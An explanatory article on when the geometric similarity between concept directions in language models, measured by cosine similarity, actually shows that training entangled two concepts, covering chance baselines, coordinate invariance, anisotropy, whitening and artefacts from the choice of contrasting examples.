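# When does geometric similarity between concept directions show that training entangled two concepts?

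## What are concept directions, and what does it mean to say that training entangled two of them?

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and much research treats concepts as directions in the space of those numbers. To find the direction for a concept such as happiness, a researcher collects texts with and without it and calculates the direction in which the model's internal state shifts between the two sets. The researcher can then measure the angle between the directions for two concepts. Researchers often take a small angle, or one well past 90 degrees, as a sign that the concepts are linked, and some attribute the link to training. For example, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* that safety training made a model's attribution of minds oppose its refusal of harmful requests.

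### Activations and the residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, the neural-network design used in nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes an output from the current vector and information from earlier positions, then adds that output to the vector. The vector at any point is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

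An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position. The number of entries in this vector, usually written d, depends on the model and is normally the same at every layer. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, lists 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama models and 12,288 for GPT-3. We can picture an activation as an arrow from the origin in a d-dimensional space called the activation space.

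Models are trained in stages, so a claim about what training did depends on which stage it refers to. A base model has only been pre-trained to predict the next token in a large body of text (two trillion tokens for Llama 2, a 2023 model used in many studies of concept directions). An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and behave safely. Developers of open models often publish both versions, so researchers can extract a concept's direction from each and see how it changed.

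### From contrasting examples to a direction

A concept direction is a vector in activation space that comes from contrasting examples that have a concept with examples that lack it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates the contrast for positive sentiment with the sentences "I am happy today because it is sunny" and "I am not happy today because it is raining". The researcher runs both through the model, records the activation at the same layer and at a matching position, such as the last token, and subtracts the second from the first. Averaging over N such pairs gives the difference in means:

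v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations on the two members of pair i, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations on the two sets. The two expressions are equal because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. In the thesis's experiments, Braun used 250 pairs for each direction.

The two sentences in the example pair differ in mood, but they also differ in weather, and only one contains the word "not". Subtraction keeps all three differences. Averaging over many pairs cancels the differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but any difference that always accompanies the concept stays in the direction.

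Researchers use concept directions for steering, ablation and probing. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, and observing how the output changes. Ablation means removing the activations' component along the direction. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

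### Cosine similarity and what chance produces

The standard measure of closeness between two directions a and b is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors in the same direction. For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product and the length of a, so the cosine stays at 0.96. Cosine similarity therefore depends only on the direction in which the activations differ between the two sets, not on how large the difference is.

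To judge whether a cosine is large, we need to know its typical size for unrelated vectors. Suppose u and v are random vectors of length 1, equally likely to point in any direction (isotropic). Rotating the space doesn't change angles, so we can let u lie along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of that average, 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates this as 0.051 for 384 dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical random pair is within a degree of a right angle.

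An appendix to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution. The density at a cosine of z is proportional to (1 − z²) raised to the power (d − 3)/2, and more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. For 4,096 dimensions, that range is −0.047 to 0.047. At a cosine of 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees, the density is roughly a billionth of its peak, so even an angle this close to a right angle is far outside what isotropic vectors produce by chance. However, trained models do not fill their activation space evenly (anisotropy), so the standard deviation of 0.016 is better treated as a floor than as a fair threshold for real directions.

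### Four claims under one word

When researchers call two concepts entangled, they may be making any of four claims:

- Geometric similarity: the two directions are close in this model.
- Co-occurrence: the concepts appear together in the examples from which the researcher extracted the directions.
- Functional link: changing one concept inside the model changes behaviour that belongs to the other.
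- Entanglement by training: a given stage of training created or strengthened that functional link.

Two concept directions can be similar because of the examples used to compute them. Suppose a researcher computes a direction for cooking as the mean activation on recipes minus the mean activation on poems, and a direction for car repair as the mean activation on tyre-changing instructions minus the same poem mean. Recipes and tyre-changing instructions are both step-by-step instructions, and poems are not, so each direction contains a large component for "instructions" and a smaller one for its own topic. If the shared component has length 2, each topic component has length 1, and all three are at right angles, then the dot product of the two directions is 4 and each direction has length √5. Their cosine is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, about fifty times the chance level.

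But no recipe in the set mentions a tyre. Suppose also that steering the model towards cooking produces recipes and never advice about cars, and that the cosine was already 0.8 in the base model. Then the directions are close, but the other three claims are false. Comparing 0.8 with 0.016 correctly rules out luck, since the similarity does have a cause, but that cause is not a link between cooking and cars.

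Geometric similarity is the easiest of the four claims to establish. It requires one model, two directions from the same layer, and a baseline, preferably the cosines among directions for unrelated concepts found by the same procedure. Braun requires even less, and counts any two directions that are not orthogonal as entangled. He adds that a change along one will then change the other feature too. By that definition almost every pair of concepts in a real model is entangled, since a cosine of exactly zero hardly ever occurs. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also measures entanglement, in this case between safety and the language of a text, by overlap, using shared features and the cosines between feature directions. It assesses the effects of interventions separately.

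The cosine between two concept directions can affect how accurately a model reads either concept. Suppose an activation is h = au + bv, where u and v are unit vectors for two concepts, and a later part of the model reads the first concept by taking the dot product with u. The result is a + b(u · v), so the second concept leaks into the reading of the first in proportion to the cosine, u · v. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, calls this leakage cross-talk and cautions that orthogonality guarantees only that the concepts don't interfere under this kind of reading. They may still be logically related, correlated in the data, or causally connected inside the model.

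The argument also assumes that the model reads a concept along the same direction it uses to represent it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these two directions can be almost orthogonal, and that different features can have almost identical representation directions, although neither can happen if all the vectors involved have lengths near 1. A difference in means describes how activations differ when a concept is present, but the cosine between two such vectors does not show how later layers read those differences.

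Co-occurrence can be measured without a model, by counting how often two concepts appear together in the data. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers trained on celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. They call concepts entangled when their directions are similar, and attribute the similarity to correlations in the data. For example, beards and neckties often appear together in pictures of men, and their directions overlap. Because the team used the same photographs to train the classifiers and to extract the directions, the overlap could have arisen at either step. These steps are easier to separate in language models, because a researcher chooses the few hundred contrasting pairs used to extract the directions but not the pre-training text. If the similarity disappears when the researcher extracts the directions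 again from examples in which the two concepts vary independently, the original examples produced it.

For a functional link the evidence has to be an intervention. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, use "entanglement" in this sense, for cases where intervening on one behaviour changes others. They steered three small instruction-tuned models and scored them on everything they had not meant to change. Steering against hallucination, for instance, moved the models' agreement with political statements, by up to 28% to the left in some cases and up to 25% to the right in others. No angle enters into that measurement. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the quantity for a single pair of behaviours as a simple difference:

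T(A→B) = B when the model is steered along A − B when it is not steered

This is the causal transfer from A to B. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so the researcher should use random directions of the same length as a control. Successful probes cannot replace this measurement of transfer. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found features that each tracked a single concept but altered several when used for steering.

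The claim that training entangled two concepts requires the most evidence because it is about a change. The finished model must have a functional link between the concepts that was weaker or absent before the stage of training in question, and comparable training without the suspected ingredient must fail to produce that link. Comparing cosines in a base model and its instruction-tuned version shows only how the angle between the directions changed. It also doesn't show which of the many things that instruction tuning changes was responsible.

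Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, ran an experiment that meets the standard on a small scale. They wrote documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. They trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, then on question-and-answer pairs that showed only one of the habits (for Ducky, the rubber-duck style). After both steps, the other habit appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. It appeared in no responses after training on the documents alone, and the question-and-answer training alone did not produce it either. The documents therefore created the link, since they were the only difference between the models trained in both steps and those trained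 only on the question-and-answer pairs.

In the same experiment, Hahm and colleagues extracted a difference-in-means direction for the rubber-duck style from the Qwen model trained on the documents, and steered the model with it. The model began to discourage friendships in up to 70% of its answers, while a model without that training did not. They then removed the style direction's component along the direction for discouraging friendships, which brings the cosine between the two to zero, and steered again. The rate still reached 60%, so overlap between the two directions cannot account for the whole effect. Both figures are the best results from a search over layers and steering strengths, so the gap between them means little.

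## Is the cosine between two directions a fact about the model or about the coordinates?

We calculate a cosine from the entries of two vectors, and those entries depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its activations. If we can change the coordinates without changing what the model does, the cosine is a fact about the coordinates, not the model. We can make such a change at the last step of a language model. In the middle layers, the network's design rules out most such changes and training favours some coordinates over others, so an ordinary cosine carries some information about the model there. To interpret it, we need to compare it with the cosines between other concepts in the same model.

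### The same outputs with different angles

A language model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of its final activation h with a vector w that belongs to that token (its word vector). It then converts the scores into probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that these dot products do not pin down the vectors. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every activation h with Ah, and replace every word vector w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Each score is then

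(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh

so every probability stays the same. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it cannot favour one version over the other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same invariance.

Angles between concept directions do change. Suppose A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that it sends (x, y) to (x + y, y). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, become (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. An activation of (4, 5) becomes (9, 5) and a word vector of (2, 3) becomes (2, 1), but the score is the same before the change, 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, and after it, 2 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 23.

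If the top right entry of A is −1 instead of 1, the cosine becomes −0.71, and if it is 3, the cosine becomes 0.95. A suitable matrix can give any two non-parallel directions any cosine between −1 and 1. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the size or sign of a cosine at the output layer.

Steering gives the same result in both versions of the model, so the causal transfer is identical even though the cosine is 0 in the original coordinates and 0.71 in the new ones. Adding α(0, 1) to the original activation raises the word's score by 3α. In the new coordinates that direction is (1, 1), and adding α(1, 1) raises the score by (2 + 1)α, which is also 3α.

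Some geometric facts do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible matrix preserves whether two directions are parallel and how many dimensions a set of directions spans. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and linear CKA, a score for comparing whole sets of activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem from 2024 that, under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in every model with the same output probabilities or in none of them. A model's outputs may therefore determine whether it represents a concept linearly, even though they do not determine the angle between that concept and another.

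### Which changes are free inside the network

The argument holds strictly only for activations that the model converts to output scores with a dot product alone. Park and colleagues limit their claims to these activations and say they do not address intermediate layers, where most studies extract concept directions.

Each layer in the middle of a typical transformer first normalises the activation it receives, usually by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. The matrix A above leaves the length of (1, 0) unchanged but stretches (0, 1) by a factor of √2. Normalisation would therefore divide the two transformed vectors by different amounts, and the rest of the layer would compute something different. No change to the layer's weights can correct this, because the correction would have to vary from one activation to the next. Rotations and uniform rescalings avoid this problem,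 because rotations preserve length and the division cancels a uniform rescaling. If the surrounding weights change to match, both leave the outputs unchanged, and both preserve cosines.

At some other points in the network, we can change the cosines without changing what the model computes. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another from the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Yao and colleagues show that we can multiply all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose without changing the model. Many current models encode token positions by rotating pairs of coordinates in these vectors, which restricts the choice of matrix but still lets us change the cosines. Cosines between keys or between queries are therefore partly arbitrary. This change does not affect the residual stream.

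A cosine in the residual stream is a fact about a trained network, but it may not be a relevant one. After normalising, each layer multiplies the activation by learned matrices, which can stretch some directions and shrink others almost to nothing. Two directions at right angles in the stream can therefore become nearly parallel inputs to the next computation. Yao and colleagues add that researchers should check a geometric fact about one set of weights across training runs before attributing it to something more general. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is more reliable, since tuning starts from the base model's weights and inherits its coordinates.

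### An inner product based on meaning

Park and colleagues respond to the ambiguity by replacing the dot product. The dot product is one example of an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. They call two concepts causally separable if the concepts can vary independently of each other. Language and gender are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both. The replacement, called a causal inner product, is any inner product that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. This orthogonality is part of the definition, so it is not a discovery about the model.

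To find such a rule, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. This leaves a family of possible rules with one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing among them, and they take the simplest:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which describes how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and which coordinates vary together. This rule is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product.

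The new rule does not depend on the coordinates. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix B, the covariance becomes BΣBᵀ, and

(Ba)ᵀ(BΣBᵀ)⁻¹(Bb) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

Suppose the word vectors start with equal variances and no correlation, and we apply the matrix from the earlier example to them. The ordinary cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.71, but the whitened cosine stays at 0.

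Park and colleagues tested the rule on 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages, calculating each direction from differences between word vectors. In Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), most pairs had whitened cosines near zero, and the larger values were mostly between related concepts. To their surprise, ordinary cosines did almost as well, except that the direction from frequent to infrequent words had high cosines with many concepts separable from it. In Gemma 2B, a smaller model from 2024, only the whitened cosines reflected meaning. These are old models, and the test covers only word vectors. But if the ordinary cosine works in one model and fails in another, researchers have to check it in each model.

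### Orthogonal nonsense

In a follow-up paper, Park and coauthors applied the whitened inner product to hierarchies of concepts in Gemma 2B. They reported, for instance, that the direction for "animal" is orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal". A forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reran their code on a set of emotions and on five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories showed the same orthogonality. So did joy and sadness, contrary to the post's expectation that they would point in opposite directions.

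The expanded version of the post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), finds the same pattern with random, untrained word vectors and explains why. Whitening makes the vectors of the whole vocabulary as close to mutually orthogonal as the space allows. If the space had at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, they could all be exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would pass the test. Gemma 2B has far more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in its 2,048-dimensional space have a typical cosine of only 0.022.

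One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the post had never estimated a direction for joy. Using the post's word lists, the author found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. The author also agreed that the paper lacked baselines, and described new ones. When the researchers paired categories with random parents, the cosines were not zero, so high dimension alone did not explain the orthogonality. When they shuffled the word vectors, the orthogonality remained, because the words in a subcategory also belong to its parent category. When they estimated the two directions from separate halves of the data, the orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled vectors but persisted for the real ones.

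The reply gives good evidence that the hierarchical result is not purely an artefact. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also concludes that hierarchical geometry is real, but traces it to how often words appear near each other. It also finds that the geometry does not require exactly orthogonal concept directions. The criticism still applies to small whitened cosines, because nonsense categories produce them too, so a small whitened cosine is not evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart.

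The figure of 0.22 is about ten times the chance level, and it is positive even though joy and sadness are opposites. A likely reason is that both lists consist of emotion words, so both directions contain whatever distinguishes emotion words from the rest of the vocabulary.

### Does training choose the coordinates?

A change of coordinates may leave the training objective unchanged but affect other parts of the training process. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) worked this out exactly for a simple recommender system. The system uses the dot product of a user vector and an item vector to predict which items the user will choose. Doubling the first entry of every user vector and halving the first entry of every item vector leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

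The regulariser, the penalty that discourages large values, determines whether training permits this rescaling. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, every rescaling is equally good. In a system with as many dimensions as items, one of these rescalings makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't change the cosines.

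A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a user entry and an item entry must multiply to 6. A penalty on the product is the same for 1 × 6 as for 2 × 3. But a penalty on the sum of squares is 37 for 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and lowest, at 12, when both entries equal √6. Steck and colleagues compare the sum-of-squares penalty to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights in deep learning. They caution that a unique cosine is not necessarily meaningful, and they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers can have different penalties.

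In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) prove a comparable result about finding concepts without labels. They train a small network to reconstruct the differences between pairs of activations. Without further constraints, the network recovers the changes in the underlying concepts only up to an unknown invertible matrix. If they also require it to reconstruct each difference from changes in as few concepts as possible, and the pairs are varied enough, only the order and scale of the concepts remain unknown.

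The best argument for the ordinary cosine concerns gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analyse a simplified model in which each text and each next token reflect a set of yes-or-no concepts. In a simplified version of the training problem, they prove that gradient descent aligns the direction in which activations shift when a concept is present with the direction in which word vectors shift. They also prove that if two concepts are unrelated and the model has learned the right probabilities, the activation shift for one is orthogonal to the word-vector shift for the other. If each concept's two directions also align, the word-vector directions for the two concepts must be orthogonal in the ordinary sense.

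This matching restricts the choice of coordinates. Under the matrix A from the first example, (0, 1) becomes (1, 1) as an activation direction but stays (0, 1) as a word-vector direction, so directions that matched before no longer match. Such a change leaves the output probabilities the same, but gradient descent would tend not to produce it.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between matching directions was 0.97 to 0.99. In Llama 2 the match was much weaker, although directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions can fail in real models. Their proof concerns the output layer, so it offers only indirect support for cosines in the middle layers.

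With enough dimensions, their simulations produced nearly orthogonal directions even for concepts that depended on each other. A cosine near zero therefore does not show that two concepts are unrelated, though gradient descent is still a reason to look for the cause of a large ordinary cosine.

### A few oversized dimensions

Anisotropy, the uneven spread of a model's activations, can raise the cosine between two vectors. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, because both have a large first entry. Without that entry, their cosine is 0.

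Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each of the 768 coordinates contributes to the cosine in four early transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet). They averaged each coordinate's contribution, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In one late layer of XLNet, the average cosine between unrelated tokens was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of it. In the final layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero. When they removed the top coordinate from the final layer, the new cosines explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that those dominating the cosine did not have a dominant effect on the models' predictions.

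*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 similarity measures on 19 models of up to seven billion parameters, scoring each measure by how well it ranks pairs of texts against human labels. Ten of the models spread their variance fairly evenly across coordinates, and on those no alternative beat the cosine by a useful margin. On the other nine, measures based on the rank order of the entries improved rank correlation by about 0.05 on average, because an enormous entry counts only as the highest rank. Across the 19 models, the gain from switching measures had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate.

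Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance, which raised the cosine's average score on the nine anisotropic models from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions barely changed the other measures' advantage. Fine-tuning for text similarity usually spreads the variance out, and most of the anisotropic models were plain language models, the kind from which researchers extract concept directions. Switching measures raised the score for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.067.

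Both studies compared the activations of whole tokens or texts. Computing a concept direction as a difference in means removes any offset that all activations share, like XLNet's 180, but it does not remove high variance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the oversized dimensions track a token's position and punctuation. If the examples with a concept tend to be longer than those without it, the difference in means will have a large entry in such a dimension. Two concepts whose examples both differ in length this way might have directions like (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.9 that comes entirely from length. If the second concept's examples are shorter instead, its direction is (−3, 0, 1) and the cosine is −0.9.

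### What centring, standardising and whitening change

Centring subtracts the average activation from every activation. This removes a shared offset that makes unrelated activations look alike. It doesn't change a difference in means, because the average cancels. But when a researcher represents each concept by a single mean, centring can make two concepts look opposed. Suppose two equally sized groups of texts have mean activations m₁ and m₂, and we subtract their joint average. The centred means are (m₁ − m₂)/2 and (m₂ − m₁)/2, which have a cosine of −1 whatever the texts are about. The average should therefore come from a large and varied body of text.

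Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that an oversized coordinate counts no more than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosines agreed better with human judgments of word similarity after this step. But coordinates that barely vary, and may hold mostly noise, now count as much as informative ones. The result also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations before standardising them generally gives different cosines, even though a rotation changes nothing about the model.

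Whitening equalises the variance in every direction and removes all correlations, and it is the only one of the three that makes cosines independent of the coordinates. But it magnifies the directions with the least variance, which are the hardest to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if there are fewer activations than dimensions.

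Whitening can also give orthogonal directions a nonzero cosine. Suppose two orthogonal directions have equal variance, and the activations along them have a correlation of ρ in the text used to estimate the covariance. In two dimensions, their whitened cosine is −ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives a cosine of −0.5, so concepts that tend to appear together look opposed. A whitened cosine therefore depends on the text used to estimate the covariance as well as on the model.

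Removing the directions with the most variance, as Parupudi did, slightly lowered the cosine's score on the ten models with evenly spread variance, because those directions carried useful information. No correction is right for every model, so researchers should report the ordinary cosine next to any corrected one.

### Which cosines to compare with

The chance level of 1/√d from the previous section assumes that every direction is equally likely. Yao and colleagues point out that this assumption depends on the coordinates, since stretching the space makes an even spread of directions uneven.

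We can estimate how much this matters. Let λᵢ be the variance of the activations along each of their principal directions. For random vectors with the same variances, the dot product has a typical size of √(Σλᵢ²) and the squared lengths are about Σλᵢ. The typical cosine is therefore roughly 1/√k, where

k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

This k, the participation ratio, is the number of dimensions that the activations effectively use. If a model with 4,096 dimensions effectively uses 100, the typical cosine between unrelated vectors is about 0.1 rather than 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is then ordinary, although it would be almost impossible if the vectors were spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions.

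Even random vectors with the right variances are too lenient a comparison, because concept directions also share features that come from how researchers extract them, as the directions for cooking and car repair did. The right null distribution, the range of cosines expected when two concepts have no special relation, comes from directions for other concepts in the same model. These directions should come from the same layer and token position, the same number of examples, and the same kind of contrast, with the same corrections applied. Fifty such concepts give 1,225 pairs, and a cosine between two concepts of interest is notable only if it lies outside nearly all of the cosines for those pairs.

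The dispute over nonsense categories suggests two refinements. The first is to test invented concepts, made by assigning examples to groups at random, to see how much similarity the procedure produces when there is no concept. The second is to derive the two directions in a pair from separate examples, because shared examples created orthogonality even among shuffled word vectors. The cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness would be more informative alongside the cosines for other pairs of emotions. If most of those are also near 0.2, the figure reflects what emotion words have in common and not a particular tie between joy and sadness.

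## How can the choice of examples make two unrelated concepts look alike?

Comparing the cosine between two concept directions with the cosines between other concept directions shows whether it is unusual, but not why. The examples may be the cause. If the two sets of examples share texts, wording or side topics, the two directions share a component, even if the model represents the concepts separately. Using too few examples has the opposite effect and hides a real similarity. We can calculate the size of each effect and test for it.

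### A shared comparison set

It is convenient to collect one set of neutral texts and subtract its mean from the mean of every concept. The directions for concepts A and B are then a = m_A − m₀ and b = m_B − m₀, where m₀ is the neutral mean. Suppose the three means have nothing to do with one another. They vary independently around a common centre, with the same variance σ² in each of the d coordinates. If we take the centre as the origin, the dot product is

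a · b = m_A · m_B − m_A · m₀ − m₀ · m_B + m₀ · m₀

The first three terms average zero because the means are independent, and the last averages dσ². The squared length of a averages 2dσ², because m_A and m₀ contribute dσ² each, and the same holds for b. With thousands of dimensions the actual values stay close to these averages, so

cos(a, b) ≈ dσ² / (2dσ²) = 0.5

We can also see this without algebra. Three independent points in a high-dimensional space are about equally far from one another, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle, and the angle at m₀ is about 60 degrees.

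The cosine changes sign if the shared set is positive in one contrast and negative in the other. Suppose a researcher computes a law direction as contracts minus recipes and a food direction as recipes minus weather reports. With recipes as m₀, the food direction is m₀ − m_B, which is −b. The dot product changes sign but the lengths stay the same, so the cosine is −0.5 and law and food look like opposites.

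The figure of 0.5 depends on the three means having equal variance. If the comparison set's mean, which both directions share, has variance σ₀² and the other two means have variance σ², the cosine is σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²). The mean of a narrow comparison set, such as poems, may lie twice as far from the centre as the concept means, which gives a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. If the mean of a broad comparison set lies a third as far from the centre as the concept means, the cosine is 0.1. Using a large, varied set of neutral examples therefore reduces the artefact but does not remove it.

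A researcher can test whether the shared neutral texts caused the similarity by extracting each direction again with its own comparison set, matched to that concept's examples in everything except the concept. If the shared texts were the cause, the similarity will disappear. Splitting the neutral texts in half, one half for each concept, is not enough, because two halves of a collection of poems have nearly the same mean. If matched texts are unavailable, the cosines among other concepts can serve as the baseline, as long as their directions use the same neutral mean. If those cosines cluster around 0.5, a cosine of about 0.5 indicates no relation.

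Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, show that matched sets are affordable at scale. They had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, the model wrote a shared setup and then two stories based on it, one for each side. This cost about $0.48 per pair for 2,000 stories. They also point out that a concept has no direction by itself, because contrasting it with a different opposite can give a different direction.

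### Yes, no and other shared wording

Matched pairs remove whatever is the same on both sides, but not what changes along with the concept. Suppose a researcher extracts two concepts from questionnaires in which "yes" is usually the answer that shows the concept. Let u₁ and u₂ be unit vectors at right angles for the two concepts, and let c be a unit vector, at right angles to both, for the difference between "yes" and "no". If each direction picks up half a unit of c, the researcher obtains

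v₁ = u₁ + 0.5c and v₂ = u₂ + 0.5c

The two directions have a dot product of 0.25 and each has a squared length of 1.25, so their cosine is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about thirteen times the chance level. If someone rewords the second questionnaire so that "no" indicates the concept, the cosine becomes −0.2, although neither concept has changed.

If "yes" shows the concept in a fraction p of the pairs and "no" shows it in the rest, the difference in means contains 2p − 1 times the yes–no difference. When the yes–no difference has length 1, a moderate imbalance of p = 75% adds half a unit of it, and p = 50% adds none. Balancing the answers removes the artefact.

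The researcher can also detect it in existing data by extracting one direction from the pairs in which "yes" shows the concept and another from the rest. These directions are u + c and u − c. Half their sum is the concept direction without the polarity, and half their difference is the polarity direction.

Answer format affects real directions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) extracted steering vectors from multiple-choice questions and found that steering towards a behaviour worked better when the answer showing that behaviour was labelled with one letter, A or B, rather than the other. Braun extracted directions for the same 36 behaviours from seven prompt formats in a Llama 2 chat model, and the cosines between formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some formats ended with the answer filled in, while others stopped where the model was about to answer.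 Braun suggests that the model computes different things at these two positions.

In a newer model, Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats and found mean cosines of roughly 0.92 to 0.97 between the resulting directions. Format probably mattered so little because they averaged the activations over each whole story, leaving out the first 50 tokens. Two of the formats also named both concepts in the prompt, but the prompt was identical for both stories in a pair, so its effect largely cancelled in the subtraction. Format is therefore a smaller concern for directions taken from long texts than for those taken from a single answer token.

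### Stock phrases, tone, length and position

Any feature that accompanies both concepts in the examples, such as the word "yes", can make their directions look alike. In refusals, that feature may be a stock phrase. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reported that the phrases "I cannot help" and "I strongly advise against" had a positive component along a refusal direction. If a researcher extracted a direction for modesty from answers such as "I cannot be sure", the shared words "I cannot" could give the modesty and refusal directions a positive cosine. To test for this, the researcher can rewrite both sets of answers without the phrase, or record activations at the end of the question, before the answer begins.

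Tone is harder to remove because it often accompanies the concept across texts. If a writer describes kind and honest characters warmly, and cruel and deceitful ones coldly, the directions for kindness and honesty will both contain warmth, even if the plots are matched. Scherbakov and colleagues tested their directions on languages, genres and story-writing models left out of the extraction, and the directions still separated the opposites almost perfectly. This rules out dependence on a feature peculiar to one genre, but the directions could still depend on a tone that accompanies the concept in every genre. A stricter test uses equal numbers of warm and cold descriptions of kind acts, and does the same for cruel acts.

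Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured the effect of length. They extracted a direction for sentiment from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They built a direction for length by averaging the two activations in each pair and contrasting the longer pairs with the shorter ones. In one model, the Yoruba sentiment direction at layer 2 was almost entirely a direction for length, since the cosine between the two was 0.997 in absolute value. It had still looked excellent when judged by consistency alone, because sentiment directions from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.943. Said and colleagues therefore accepted a layer only if the absolute cosine between its sentiment and length directions was below 0.15.

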